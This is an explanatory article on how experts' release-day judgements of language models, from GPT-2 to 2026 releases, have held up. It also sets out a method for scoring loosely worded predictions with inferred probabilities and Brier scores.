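# How expert judgements of new language models have held up

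## What is a release-time judgement, and which models have been judged?

A release-time judgement is an expert's public statement, made within weeks of a language model's release, about how much the model matters and, quite often, what no model of its kind will ever do. A language model is a computer program trained to predict which words come next in a text. With further training, it can also answer questions, write code or operate other software. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies release new models several times a year, and each major release prompts a round of these judgements. Experts have been making them since GPT-2 appeared in February 2019, so anyone can now compare the older ones with what later models did.

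### How developers train a language model

Many of these judgements are based on how the models are trained. The reasoning is that a program that only predicts words cannot do certain things. It therefore helps to know what the training consists of.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 0.9, it would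 be about 0.11. Learning grammar and learning facts about France both help lower the average penalty.

OpenAI described how it trained GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, chosen because they were linked from posts with at least three points on the forum Reddit. GPT-2 could translate and summarise to some extent, although OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically to do either. OpenAI attributed this to the examples of such tasks that occur naturally in varied web text.

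A model that has only been through this stage continues text, which isn't always helpful. Given a question, it may produce three more questions. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further on examples of requests and good responses. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had people write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The next step was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To score ChatGPT's answers, people ranked alternative answers by preference, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the scores.

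Since 2024 developers have also used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. In this training, the score typically depends on whether the final answer is correct. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that the accuracy of its first such model, o1, rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time on each problem. On the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program picked from 1,000 attempts.

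The last three figures are for the same model. They differ because of elicitation, the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance. Such differences make it hard to say without qualification what a model cannot do.

### Scaling and benchmarks

Scaling means improving models by adding computing power, data and parameters. GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters of its predecessor, GPT, and more than ten times the training data. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI conjectured in 2019 that performance would keep rising with more data and computing power, and much of the disagreement among experts since then has been about whether it would, and how far. Reasoning models complicated the dispute because they gave developers something else to scale.

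Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An important one for GPT-2 was LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 63.24% of the words right, compared with a previous record of 59.23% and human scores above 95%. Researchers also score LAMBADA by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average penalty described above. GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity from 99 to 8.6, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing blindly among 8.6 equally likely words. A commentator could therefore honestly describe GPT-2's performance on this test as either a modest four-point gain or a more than tenfold improvement, depending on the measure.

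Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once the best ones score near the maximum. According to OpenAI, this had happened by September 2024 to GSM8K and MATH, two standard collections of mathematics problems. Two years later it had happened to much harder tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The tests on which models still score well below the maximum tend to imitate paid work. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports 41.3% for that model and 17.9% for the previous version.

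### The models

These are the releases that have drawn the most expert comment.

| Date | Model | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Coherent text over a page or more; rudimentary translation and summarising without training for either |
| Mid-2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion parameters; could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | A free chatbot that anyone could use |
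| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Images as well as text as input; high marks on many professional and school exams |
| 12 September and 20 December 2024 | o1 and o3 (OpenAI) | Long written reasoning before the answer; large gains in mathematics, science and programming |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | One system that chooses between a quick reply and longer reasoning |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software |
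| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Days of work on one loosely defined problem, with hundreds of subordinate agents |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Record scores on professional and scientific tasks at a much lower cost |

What counts as news in a model release has changed since 2019, when a readable paragraph was enough. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic listed a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours, as one item among several. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* focused on getting better results from less output. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Keverenge (2026) put Astra's cost per task at less than a third of its predecessor's.

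Some of these dates mark an announcement or a limited release, so some release-time judgements concern models that the speaker had no way of trying. OpenAI feared that people would use the full GPT-2 to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it first published only a much smaller version and then released larger ones in stages. It announced o3 in December 2024 and made it available the following April. Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations only, as part of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software with partners such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Nine weeks later, the company put a model of the same class on general release as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and against questions about sensitive biology (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

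### Four kinds of claim in one sentence

Here is an invented example of a familiar kind of release-time judgement: "This is the biggest advance in years. The model can turn a one-line description into a working program, but it only matches patterns in its training data, so it will never find a flaw that no programmer has already written about."

- "The biggest advance in years" is a significance claim, about how much the release matters. It has no agreed unit of measurement, and as the LAMBADA figures show, an honest speaker can often find a number for either view.
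- "Can turn a one-line description into a working program" is a capability claim. One fair demonstration goes a long way towards settling it, though "can" leaves open how often. OpenAI attached a rate to its own claim for GPT-2: reasonable samples about half the time on topics common in the training data, and worse on technical ones.
- "Will never find a flaw that no programmer has already written about" is a limit claim. A single later model can refute it, and no number of failures can prove it.
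- "It only matches patterns in its training data" is a claim about causes. It concerns what goes on inside the model, and watching the model succeed or fail does not test it directly.

The word "since" turns the last two into an argument from principle, an argument that a kind of system cannot do something because of how its makers built or trained it. If a later model does find such a flaw, the argument has failed, but this doesn't show which part was wrong. The model may do more than match patterns, or matching patterns may be enough to find new flaws. Speakers whose limit claims have failed can legitimately accept the second explanation and keep their view of the mechanism, as long as they stop inferring the limit from it.

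People can also defend a failed prediction by saying that the later model is of a different kind. Someone who held in 2020 that a next-word predictor could never solve competition mathematics might say that o1 doesn't count, because reinforcement learning has made it something other than a next-word predictor. Whether that is fair depends on what the original statement covered. "GPT-3 cannot", "language models cannot" and "no machine trained on text alone can" are different claims, and people switch between them on release day. Deciding whether such a claim turned out to be right requires scoring rules.

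Claims differ in subject as well as kind. They may concern what a model can do at its best, how reliably it does it, how it will affect the economy, or whether it "understands" anything. An expert may have a good record on one of these questions and a poor record on another. For example, chatbots' success in exams does not disprove a prediction that they would keep making things up.

### Who counts as an expert

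Four groups supply most of the judgements worth tracking. One group is the researchers and leaders of the AI companies, who have usually worked with a model for weeks or months before anyone else sees it, and who have money and reputation at stake. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", as quoted in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he was making a significance claim about his own product. Companies also make limit claims about their models. In the June 2026 system card (the safety and testing report that goes with a model) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its research staff, especially the senior ones. The people who made that judgement had used the model heavily.

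Academic machine-learning researchers know the methods but seldom the details of a particular model, because developers disclose little. For example, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the training data of GPT-5.2 as material from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. A professor can't tell from this description whether a particular exam question was in the training data.

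Scholars in adjacent fields, mainly linguistics, cognitive science, philosophy and mathematics, draw on theories of language and thought that predate the models, and have made many of the best-known arguments from principle. The four groups also include independent writers with a documented record, such as the programmer Simon Willison, who test new models and publish dated notes on them. The groups exclude investors, politicians and celebrities, however large their audiences.

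People move between the groups, so a person's group depends on the position they held on the day of the statement. Of the seven people named on the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark later co-founded Anthropic, now OpenAI's main rival. Ilya Sutskever also left to start a competing company, and Miles Brundage became an independent policy researcher.

### Why release day

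A statement about a model made on release day is a forecast, even if the speaker thinks of it as a description. The speaker has had little time to test the model and has to rely on a general view of what such systems can and cannot do, which later events then test. A statement made a year later is much easier to get right, so it is a much weaker test of that view.

Most of the evidence available on release day comes from the company selling the model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had run most of the Mythos 5 evaluations in-house. In its table for Fable 5.2, different laboratories' scores on one cybersecurity benchmark are based on different tasks, so comparing them is doubtful. OpenAI disclosed that it had hand-picked the GPT-2 samples on its page. Outside testers who get early access have little time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to o1 before its release but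 could not confidently put an upper bound on its abilities in the time it was given. Stein-Perlman (2024) relayed this finding in *OpenAI o1* on the day of the release.

Experts judge new models without waiting for better evidence. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, endorsed the decision to restrict Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model. By the next day Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, was calling the project a consequential breakthrough, based mainly on the company's own count of vulnerabilities. Even reviewers who test a model themselves can end up judging a different version from the one released. OpenAI dated its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 17 November, and within a day Keverenge had gathered complaints from early testers about unproductive loops and abandoned tasks. Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI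 employee, answered that the company had changed the models substantially in the last three or four days before launch and that some of the reviewers had probably missed the changes.

Meanwhile, a great many people are listening to the experts. ChatGPT soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history (HISTORY.com editors, 2025, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*), and its users had to rely on others to tell them what it was. Governments and investors can also act quickly. Within days of Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew it and Mythos 5 on the US government's orders. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) includes this in the models' "checkered history". In January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market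 value in one day, while experts were still arguing about what R1 had cost to train.

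## How can a loosely worded statement be scored?

Most public statements about a new technology are too vague to score without first deciding what they meant. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, had this problem when he tried to check the accuracy of old long-range forecasts. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is not, because nobody said how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. The forecasters also rarely gave a number for their confidence. Release-time judgements have the same problems, and many have no date either.

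Political analysts also word their forecasts loosely, and Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) worked out how to score them in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. They listed the future events mentioned in 14 published documents, most of them from the private intelligence company Stratfor. Several readers wrote down how probable each event was according to the document, regardless of their own views. Other people, who had not seen the documents, researched whether the events had happened and could settle 187 of the 237. Muehlhauser wanted to see more tests of this method before he relied on it, which seems fair, but it is the closest published precedent for scoring what experts say about language models.

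### The procedure

Adapted to release-time judgements, the method has seven steps:

1. Choose the people and the time window before looking at any outcomes. The list might be everyone whom three chosen newspapers quoted on GPT-4 in the four weeks after its release.
2. Record each person's exact words, the date, the position they held that day and the reason they gave.
3. Split each remark into separate claims.
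4. For each claim, write a resolution rule (the test that decides whether it came true) and set a date for applying it.
5. Turn the speaker's wording into a probability. Several readers do this independently, and the auditor averages their numbers.
6. Have two people grade the outcome without knowing who made the claim, with a third to break ties.
7. Report how many of each speaker's claims nobody could grade.

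LabDerIA's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* describes how a research group in Mexico split 65 published expert predictions about AI and law into 141 claims.

The earlier invented remark said that a model only matches patterns and so will never find a new flaw. The limit claim, that it will never find one, might be scored as wrong if a language model finds a security flaw in published software without being told where to look, the software's maintainers confirm the flaw, and no earlier public description of it exists. The claim about matching patterns has no such test, so it is counted as ungradable. The number of ungradable claims matters because someone who makes twenty remarks, of which only two are precise enough to grade, can look infallible if those two are right.

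The rule should be neither easier nor harder to meet than the speaker's own words imply. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) warned against weakening arguments one dislikes or strengthening arguments one likes. They had a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 and analysed the 95 that gave a date for its arrival. Their treatment of the philosopher John Lucas shows that the advice is hard to follow. Lucas argued in 1961 that machine intelligence was impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of certain statements about itself. Armstrong and Sotala extracted from this the milder prediction that programmers of advanced AI would have to deal with the problem of self-reference, and said openly that this version was more likely to be true. An auditor who scored it would be giving Lucas credit for a much weaker claim than the one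 he made.

Graders also make mistakes. When two of Lehner's graders both gave a verdict on an event, they agreed 79% of the time. From this, the researchers estimated that each grader was right about 88% of the time.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

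The auditor averages the scores across claims. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, a useful baseline for knowing nothing.

The formula rewards forecasters for giving the probability they believe. If an event has a chance *q* of happening and a forecaster says *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero when *p* equals *q*, so neither exaggerating nor hedging can improve the expected score. This is an incentive only for people who give numbers and know they will be scored, and most release-day commentators don't give numbers or expect to be scored.

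The second term depends on how uncertain the event was. A perfectly calibrated speaker who talks only about events with a 75% chance will average about 0.19, while one who talks only about events with a 95% chance will average about 0.05. The second speaker's score is better only because the events were easier to predict. Experts' scores are therefore comparable only where they judged the same tasks or equally difficult ones, and anyone who wants to weight experts by past performance needs to account for differences in difficulty first.

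Suppose that in June 2023 three people commented on whether a language model would find a previously unreported security flaw, and an auditor set June 2026 as the date to check. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws, so the outcome is 1.

| Invented statement | Probability assigned | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Language models will never do this" | 0.03 | 0.94 |
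| The same statement, read more generously | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| "Not for years" | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| "Soon" | 0.8 | 0.04 |

The person who said "never" comes last whether the auditor reads it as a probability of 0.03 or 0.15. Only a reading above 0.3 would change the ranking, and that would be hard to defend. If no model had found such a flaw by the deadline, the order would be reversed under either reading, with "never" scoring 0.001 or 0.02, "not for years" 0.09 and "soon" 0.64.

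The probability an auditor assigns to a loose word can affect the verdict on a longer record. Suppose a sceptic says "never" about ten tasks and models master three of them by the deadline. If "never" is coded as 0.03, the sceptic's average Brier score is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. If it is coded as 0.15, the average is 0.23, which is better. The auditor's choice of number therefore decides whether the sceptic appears to know something. It is sensible to publish the results under both codings and treat any ranking that flips between them as undecided.

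The date matters just as much for "not for years". Over three years, a reasonable reading is a 0.3 probability of success. Over one year, the probability would be nearer 0.1, and over ten years the phrase might even mean that success is more likely than not. The auditor therefore has to set the date before the readers assign a probability.

### What number does "never" stand for?

Psychologists have been asking people to translate probability phrases into numbers for more than half a century. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, merged several of these studies into a table of 115 phrases. The table puts "impossible" at 0.00, "almost impossible" at 0.08, "not possible" at 0.10 and "very unlikely" at 0.12. "Impossible" and "not possible" ought to mean the same thing, so the gap between them suggests how rough these numbers are.

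"Never" isn't in that table. In the experiment reported in *Quantifying the qualities of language*, people placed "never" and "impossible" closer to 0 than they placed "always" to 100, with "always" averaging only 85. Individuals also differ a great deal. In survey figures from *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022), the median reading of "almost no chance" is 2%, with a spread of 17 percentage points. A fair range for "never" therefore seems to be 0.03 to 0.15, which covers readings from nearly literal to a forceful way of saying "very unlikely".

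Claims about models' limits are harder to code than claims about their capabilities, because people interpret negatively worded phrases less precisely, as *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes in its review of this research. The same review reports that language models interpret probability words broadly as people do, but that their prior beliefs about a statement distort the interpretation, and this distortion is much larger than in people. This could affect machine-graded projects, such as the set of claims by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

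Words for middling probabilities cause a different problem. More than 5,000 people took Kucharski's quiz, described in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, and they disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which British officials define as a 40–50% chance. Duan and colleagues' table puts "may" at about 0.5, so a speaker who says that a model "may" soon do something scores about 0.25 whatever happens. That score is right because the statement favours neither outcome, although such speakers often claim credit afterwards.

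Some readers tend to infer higher probabilities than others. Of the three people who read all of Lehner's documents, one gave the events an average probability of 0.71 and another 0.62. An auditor should use the same readers for every speaker, or the sceptics may score worse than the enthusiasts only because different people read their statements.

### Choices that decide the verdict

An auditor who has the exact words and a date still has to decide what would count as success. Several of these decisions can cause a right answer to be scored as wrong.

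A claim about a model's limits may not make clear whether it covers that model alone or all models of its kind. In a 1965 report, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that various feats were impossible for a "digital computer". Read literally, that covers every computer ever built. But Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts, noted that Dreyfus made clear elsewhere in the report that he meant computers programmed with the techniques of the time. On that reading, Muehlhauser judged Dreyfus's criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

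The reason a speaker gives for a claim about a language model is usually the best guide to the claim's scope, so the record should include it. If someone says that GPT-3 cannot do a task because it has learned only from text, the claim applies to every model that learns only from text. If the reason given is that GPT-3 is too small, a larger model might still be able to do the task. Where the scope remains unclear, the auditor can grade both readings and publish both verdicts.

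Scorers must also decide whether one success is enough. A single success that others can reproduce refutes "No model will ever do this", but scoring "No model will do this reliably" requires a success rate and a number of trials. In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four tasks on a published list by the end of the year, and added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were "reliably solved". One of the tasks was to construct, reliably, more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. Jessica Taylor, who reviews AI predictions each year on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, marked the main prediction correct. A reader replied that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably do the coding task. Her verdict stands either way, since one more success would not bring the total above four. But the reply shows that people can disagree about whether the same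 model has passed, especially when nobody has said how many times it must succeed.

The rule also has to specify how the model is tested, including the number of attempts, the computing time and the tools allowed. OpenAI's o1 scored below 80% on the AIME mathematics exam with one attempt at each problem and above 80% with 64. If a sceptic had predicted that o1 would not reach 80%, a rule that left out the number of attempts would support either verdict. For a claim that something is impossible, the rule can reasonably allow any amount of computing time and any tools, as long as nobody supplies the answer. For a claim about ordinary use, the fairer test is one attempt at the settings a customer would normally use.

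A test question published before a model's training ended may be in its training data, perhaps with the solution. Taylor anticipated this in 2023, when she posed a small word puzzle that asked for a sequence of 20 words with particular repetitions. She wrote that models might come to solve "this exact prompt" but probably not something similar that people find easy. By January 2026, according to a reader, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved it on the first try. Taylor graded herself wrong and said that she had underestimated progress. But success on the published puzzle tests only the first half of her prediction. Testing the second half requires new puzzles of the same difficulty. An auditor can write these for most short tasks, and should note when a model passes only the published version.

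Finally, the measure has to fit the claim. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years deep learning was "going to do better than radiologists". *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, lists this as a miss, citing growth in the number of radiologists in the United States from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That growth is good evidence against the advice to stop training radiologists, but weak evidence about whether software could read scans better than they could by 2021. Testing that capability claim requires comparing accuracy on the same scans. If the website had scored the advice and the capability claim separately, the verdicts might have differed.

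Even a prediction that includes a number can be unclear about what is being measured. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months. Taylor marked this "false in the relevant sense" because she thought counting lines was the wrong measure. Her readers argued about whether he had meant all code everywhere, code that large technology companies adopt, economically useful code, or Anthropic's own code.

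Some graders deal with such difficulties by giving partial credit, but this adds another choice that can change the result. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review whose authors grade their own forecasts, reports a success rate of 48% over 69 forecasts if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits earn half a point. For the ten forecasts it made in 2025, giving half points raises the rate from 20% to 45%.

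### Hindsight and selection

Knowing the outcome may change how a grader reads a speaker's words. "A fair chance" sounds more confident once the event has happened. Lehner and colleagues tested for this by comparing older Stratfor documents, which their readers saw years afterwards, with newer ones read at the start of the forecast period. If knowing the outcome had swayed the readers, the older documents should have looked more accurate, but they looked less accurate. In the older documents, events that happened had received probabilities only 0.15 higher, on average, than events that didn't, compared with a gap of 0.37 in the newer ones. This is reassuring, though it is one comparison, with about fifty forecasts in each set, and the sets covered different years.

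Hindsight can also affect how the resolution rule is written, though Lehner's comparison did not test this. Someone writing a rule in late 2026 knows that models do very well at research mathematics and still fail at most freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. They can choose whichever test gives the verdict they want on a loosely worded 2020 claim about "real intellectual work". Hiding the name of the statement's author from the rule writer helps. Where that isn't possible, Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether the statement would seem more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett.

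Choosing which statements to grade can distort the results more than any of this. The website The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects forecasts from the 1950s onwards. Under the rules on its *Methodology & scope* page, a closed entry must have been falsified by events or retracted by the speaker. Forecasts that came true are left out, so readers can't use the Archive to work out how often anyone was right. Entries must also name a year or a short window, and must concern the arrival of human-level AI or severe effects on jobs and society. "No language model will ever do this" doesn't qualify, even if it proves false. As a result, the Archive contains many errors by enthusiasts and hardly any by sceptics. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a similar list of 23 failed predictions, does include Dreyfus as an example of too much pessimism.

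Quotations that have aged badly also tend to circulate unchecked. The Archive includes a 1970 prediction, attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser traced it to an article in *Life* magazine and found that Minsky had denied saying it. Other researchers the journalist interviewed complained of invented quotations, and the article misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald". The Archive also includes Andrew Ng's remark that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". Ng set no deadline, but the Archive gives the forecast a target date of 2021 and lists it as falsified.

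AI Forecast Ledger is more useful because it does record successes. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts. One of the five had come true, a prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. These five are not a random sample of predictions about AI, because the website looks for the "loudest" ones. Even if they were, one success in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 70%.

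Famous predictions about AI tend to be more optimistic than typical ones. Histories of AI often quote the optimism of Minsky and of Herbert Simon, another founder of the field. But in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought that human-level machine intelligence was more than 50 years away, and only 27% expected it within 20 years. The pattern also appears in later data. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who make public predictions give earlier dates for AI than similar people do in surveys. An auditor who starts from famous quotations will therefore overestimate how optimistic experts are, which is the main reason to fix the list of people in advance.

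Claims without a deadline bias the score because events can settle them in only one direction. If a sceptic said models would "never" do ten tasks and they have since done three, the sceptic scores zero out of three when the auditor counts only settled claims, and seven out of ten when the auditor counts claims that still stand. A claim that models will do something "eventually" has the opposite bias, since it can come true but can never be refuted. An auditor can correct for this by checking both kinds of claim on the same dates, such as two and five years after each statement, and describing a surviving "never" as not yet refuted. Early dates favour sceptics and late dates favour enthusiasts, so it helps to report results for more than one date.

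An auditor who takes all these precautions can still make a clerical error. Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding rested on a misread spreadsheet. The column they had apparently taken to show whether a person was an expert recorded how that person had arrived at the prediction, and several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, which Grace could find because they had published their data.

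## What did experts say about GPT-2 and GPT-3, and how did it hold up?

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it claimed that the model wrote better and more varied text than any earlier program, and that releasing the full model might do harm. These two claims should be judged separately. Many newspapers merged them into a story about an AI too dangerous to publish, and experts aimed much of their criticism at that story.

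### GPT-2 and the danger claim

OpenAI feared that GPT-2 could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, and automate spam, phishing, and abusive or fake social media posts. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data, and the training code. It called this an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. In its announcement, OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications" but did not call the model too dangerous to release.

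Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using the danger of GPT-2 as clickbait. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning professor, reported her criticism in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019) and added his own. He agreed with OpenAI that fake text posed some risk, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained a network to forge product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he couldn't see what OpenAI gained by withholding GPT-2 when he expected any of tens of other laboratories to produce a similar advance within "a month or two".

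In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued that secrecy was the wrong defence. He wrote that governments have to restrict destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them. Photoshop, he argued, did little damage because everyone had heard of it. He also thought that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. In the best-known one, a story about unicorns, the animals have one horn in the first sentence and four in the next. Zhang had to correct part of his case because he had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples. The right ones were much closer in quality to those OpenAI had picked.

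The smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, a version about three times as large in May, one with 774 million parameters in August, and the full model on 5 November 2019, as Synced (2019) reported that day. In OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company summarised what it had learned over the nine months:

- Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million version 6.72, so releasing the larger one seemed to add little risk.
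- Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.
- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.
- It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The claim that people could misuse GPT-2 was right, since the Middlebury researchers did it. The fear that people would misuse it on a large scale did not come true. The nine months before the full release are weak evidence of this, because for most of that time few outsiders had the full model, and OpenAI could not see everything that people did with the smaller ones. But anyone could download the full model after November, and GPT-2 still didn't cause the flood of fake news predicted in headlines.

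OpenAI had also warned about large language models in general, and that warning has held up better than its warning about GPT-2. In May 2024 it reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations using its models, although it found no sign that the models had meaningfully increased the operations' audiences. Zhang and Lipton were more accurate than OpenAI about GPT-2 itself, but OpenAI was right about the direction of the technology, though several years early.

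### Was GPT-2 anything new?

Lipton called the results "interesting but not surprising" and a step along the path the whole field was already on. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* suggested that an honest headline would have been that OpenAI had improved its text generator.

Lipton's description of the method was correct. OpenAI also described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its predecessor. His forecast about other laboratories was roughly right, but it came true later than he expected. By OpenAI's account, larger models from other groups appeared between August and November. He did not mention that continuing with the same method might matter more than any new idea. A reader who took "not surprising" to mean "not important" would have been badly prepared for the next four years.

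The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander drew the opposite conclusion. In his essay "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence", published on 19 February 2019, he emphasized that the model had picked up skills, such as translation, that nobody had set out to teach it. A machine-learning researcher wrote to him that GPT-2 was still only a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher". Alexander replied that people also learn by blending what they have read, just more finely.

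"A step toward" is hard to grade because almost any advance could count as one. Alexander's essay from the day before, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), is more useful. It discusses a GPT-2 story in the style of *The Lord of the Rings* that got the setting, the characters and the heroic speeches right but did not keep track of whether there were one or two Rings. Alexander thought this resembled a dream and offered three explanations. The first two came from theories of sleep and neural networks that he admitted he didn't understand. The third, which required the least theory, was that "maybe this is just what bad prediction machines sound like". It led to the best prediction, which was that a better predictor of the same kind should lose track less often, as later models did.

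### Marcus's prompts

Gary Marcus's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (January 2020) was the most detailed sceptical assessment of GPT-2. It began with six of the model's strengths and called its fluency a major advance. Marcus then tested whether GPT-2 could keep track of simple facts by writing the start of a passage and letting the model continue it. GPT-2 added one trophy to two on a table and got five. It counted 24 cookies on four plates that held one cookie each. It also wrote that a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English and that a person from Cleveland spoke fluent Spanish. GPT-2 got 20.6% right on a small benchmark that Marcus created.

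Marcus saw GPT-2 as a test of an old question, whether a mind can learn everything from experience or needs some built-in structure. GPT-2 had no built-in grammar or notion of objects, time or cause. He argued that despite every advantage in data and computing power, its knowledge was still "superficial and unreliable", and concluded that it was time to invest in different approaches. He was arguing against Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who had told *The New Yorker* that perfect prediction of the next word would amount to understanding.

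Marcus's observations were accurate, but his advice was wrong, or at least following it in 2020 would have meant missing the existing approach's most productive period to date. He had hedged by writing that the experiment had failed "so far", and GPT-3 appeared four months later.

### What experts said about GPT-3

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 in the paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Tom Brown and colleagues found that on some tasks, GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt came close to systems trained for that task alone, which typically needed thousands of examples.

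Few researchers reacted to GPT-3 at first. The excitement began in July, when people with early access posted what they had made with it. On 19 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the hype was "way too much". He said GPT-3 was impressive but still made very silly mistakes and was only an early glimpse of what was coming. He was right on every point, though the last one also promoted his company's next product.

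On 30 July the philosophy website Daily Nous published short essays by several philosophers. David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness, called GPT-3 one of the most interesting and important AI systems so far. He thought it suggested a "mindless" route to general intelligence. Predicting text takes no thought, he argued, but predicting it very well may require some general abilities, and GPT-3 showed traces of them. His judgement of GPT-3's importance has held up well. Shannon Vallor replied, in effect, that understanding is a continuing labour of making sense of the world, not something a system displays in a single exchange. No test result since then clearly bears on her claim, so it can't be graded.

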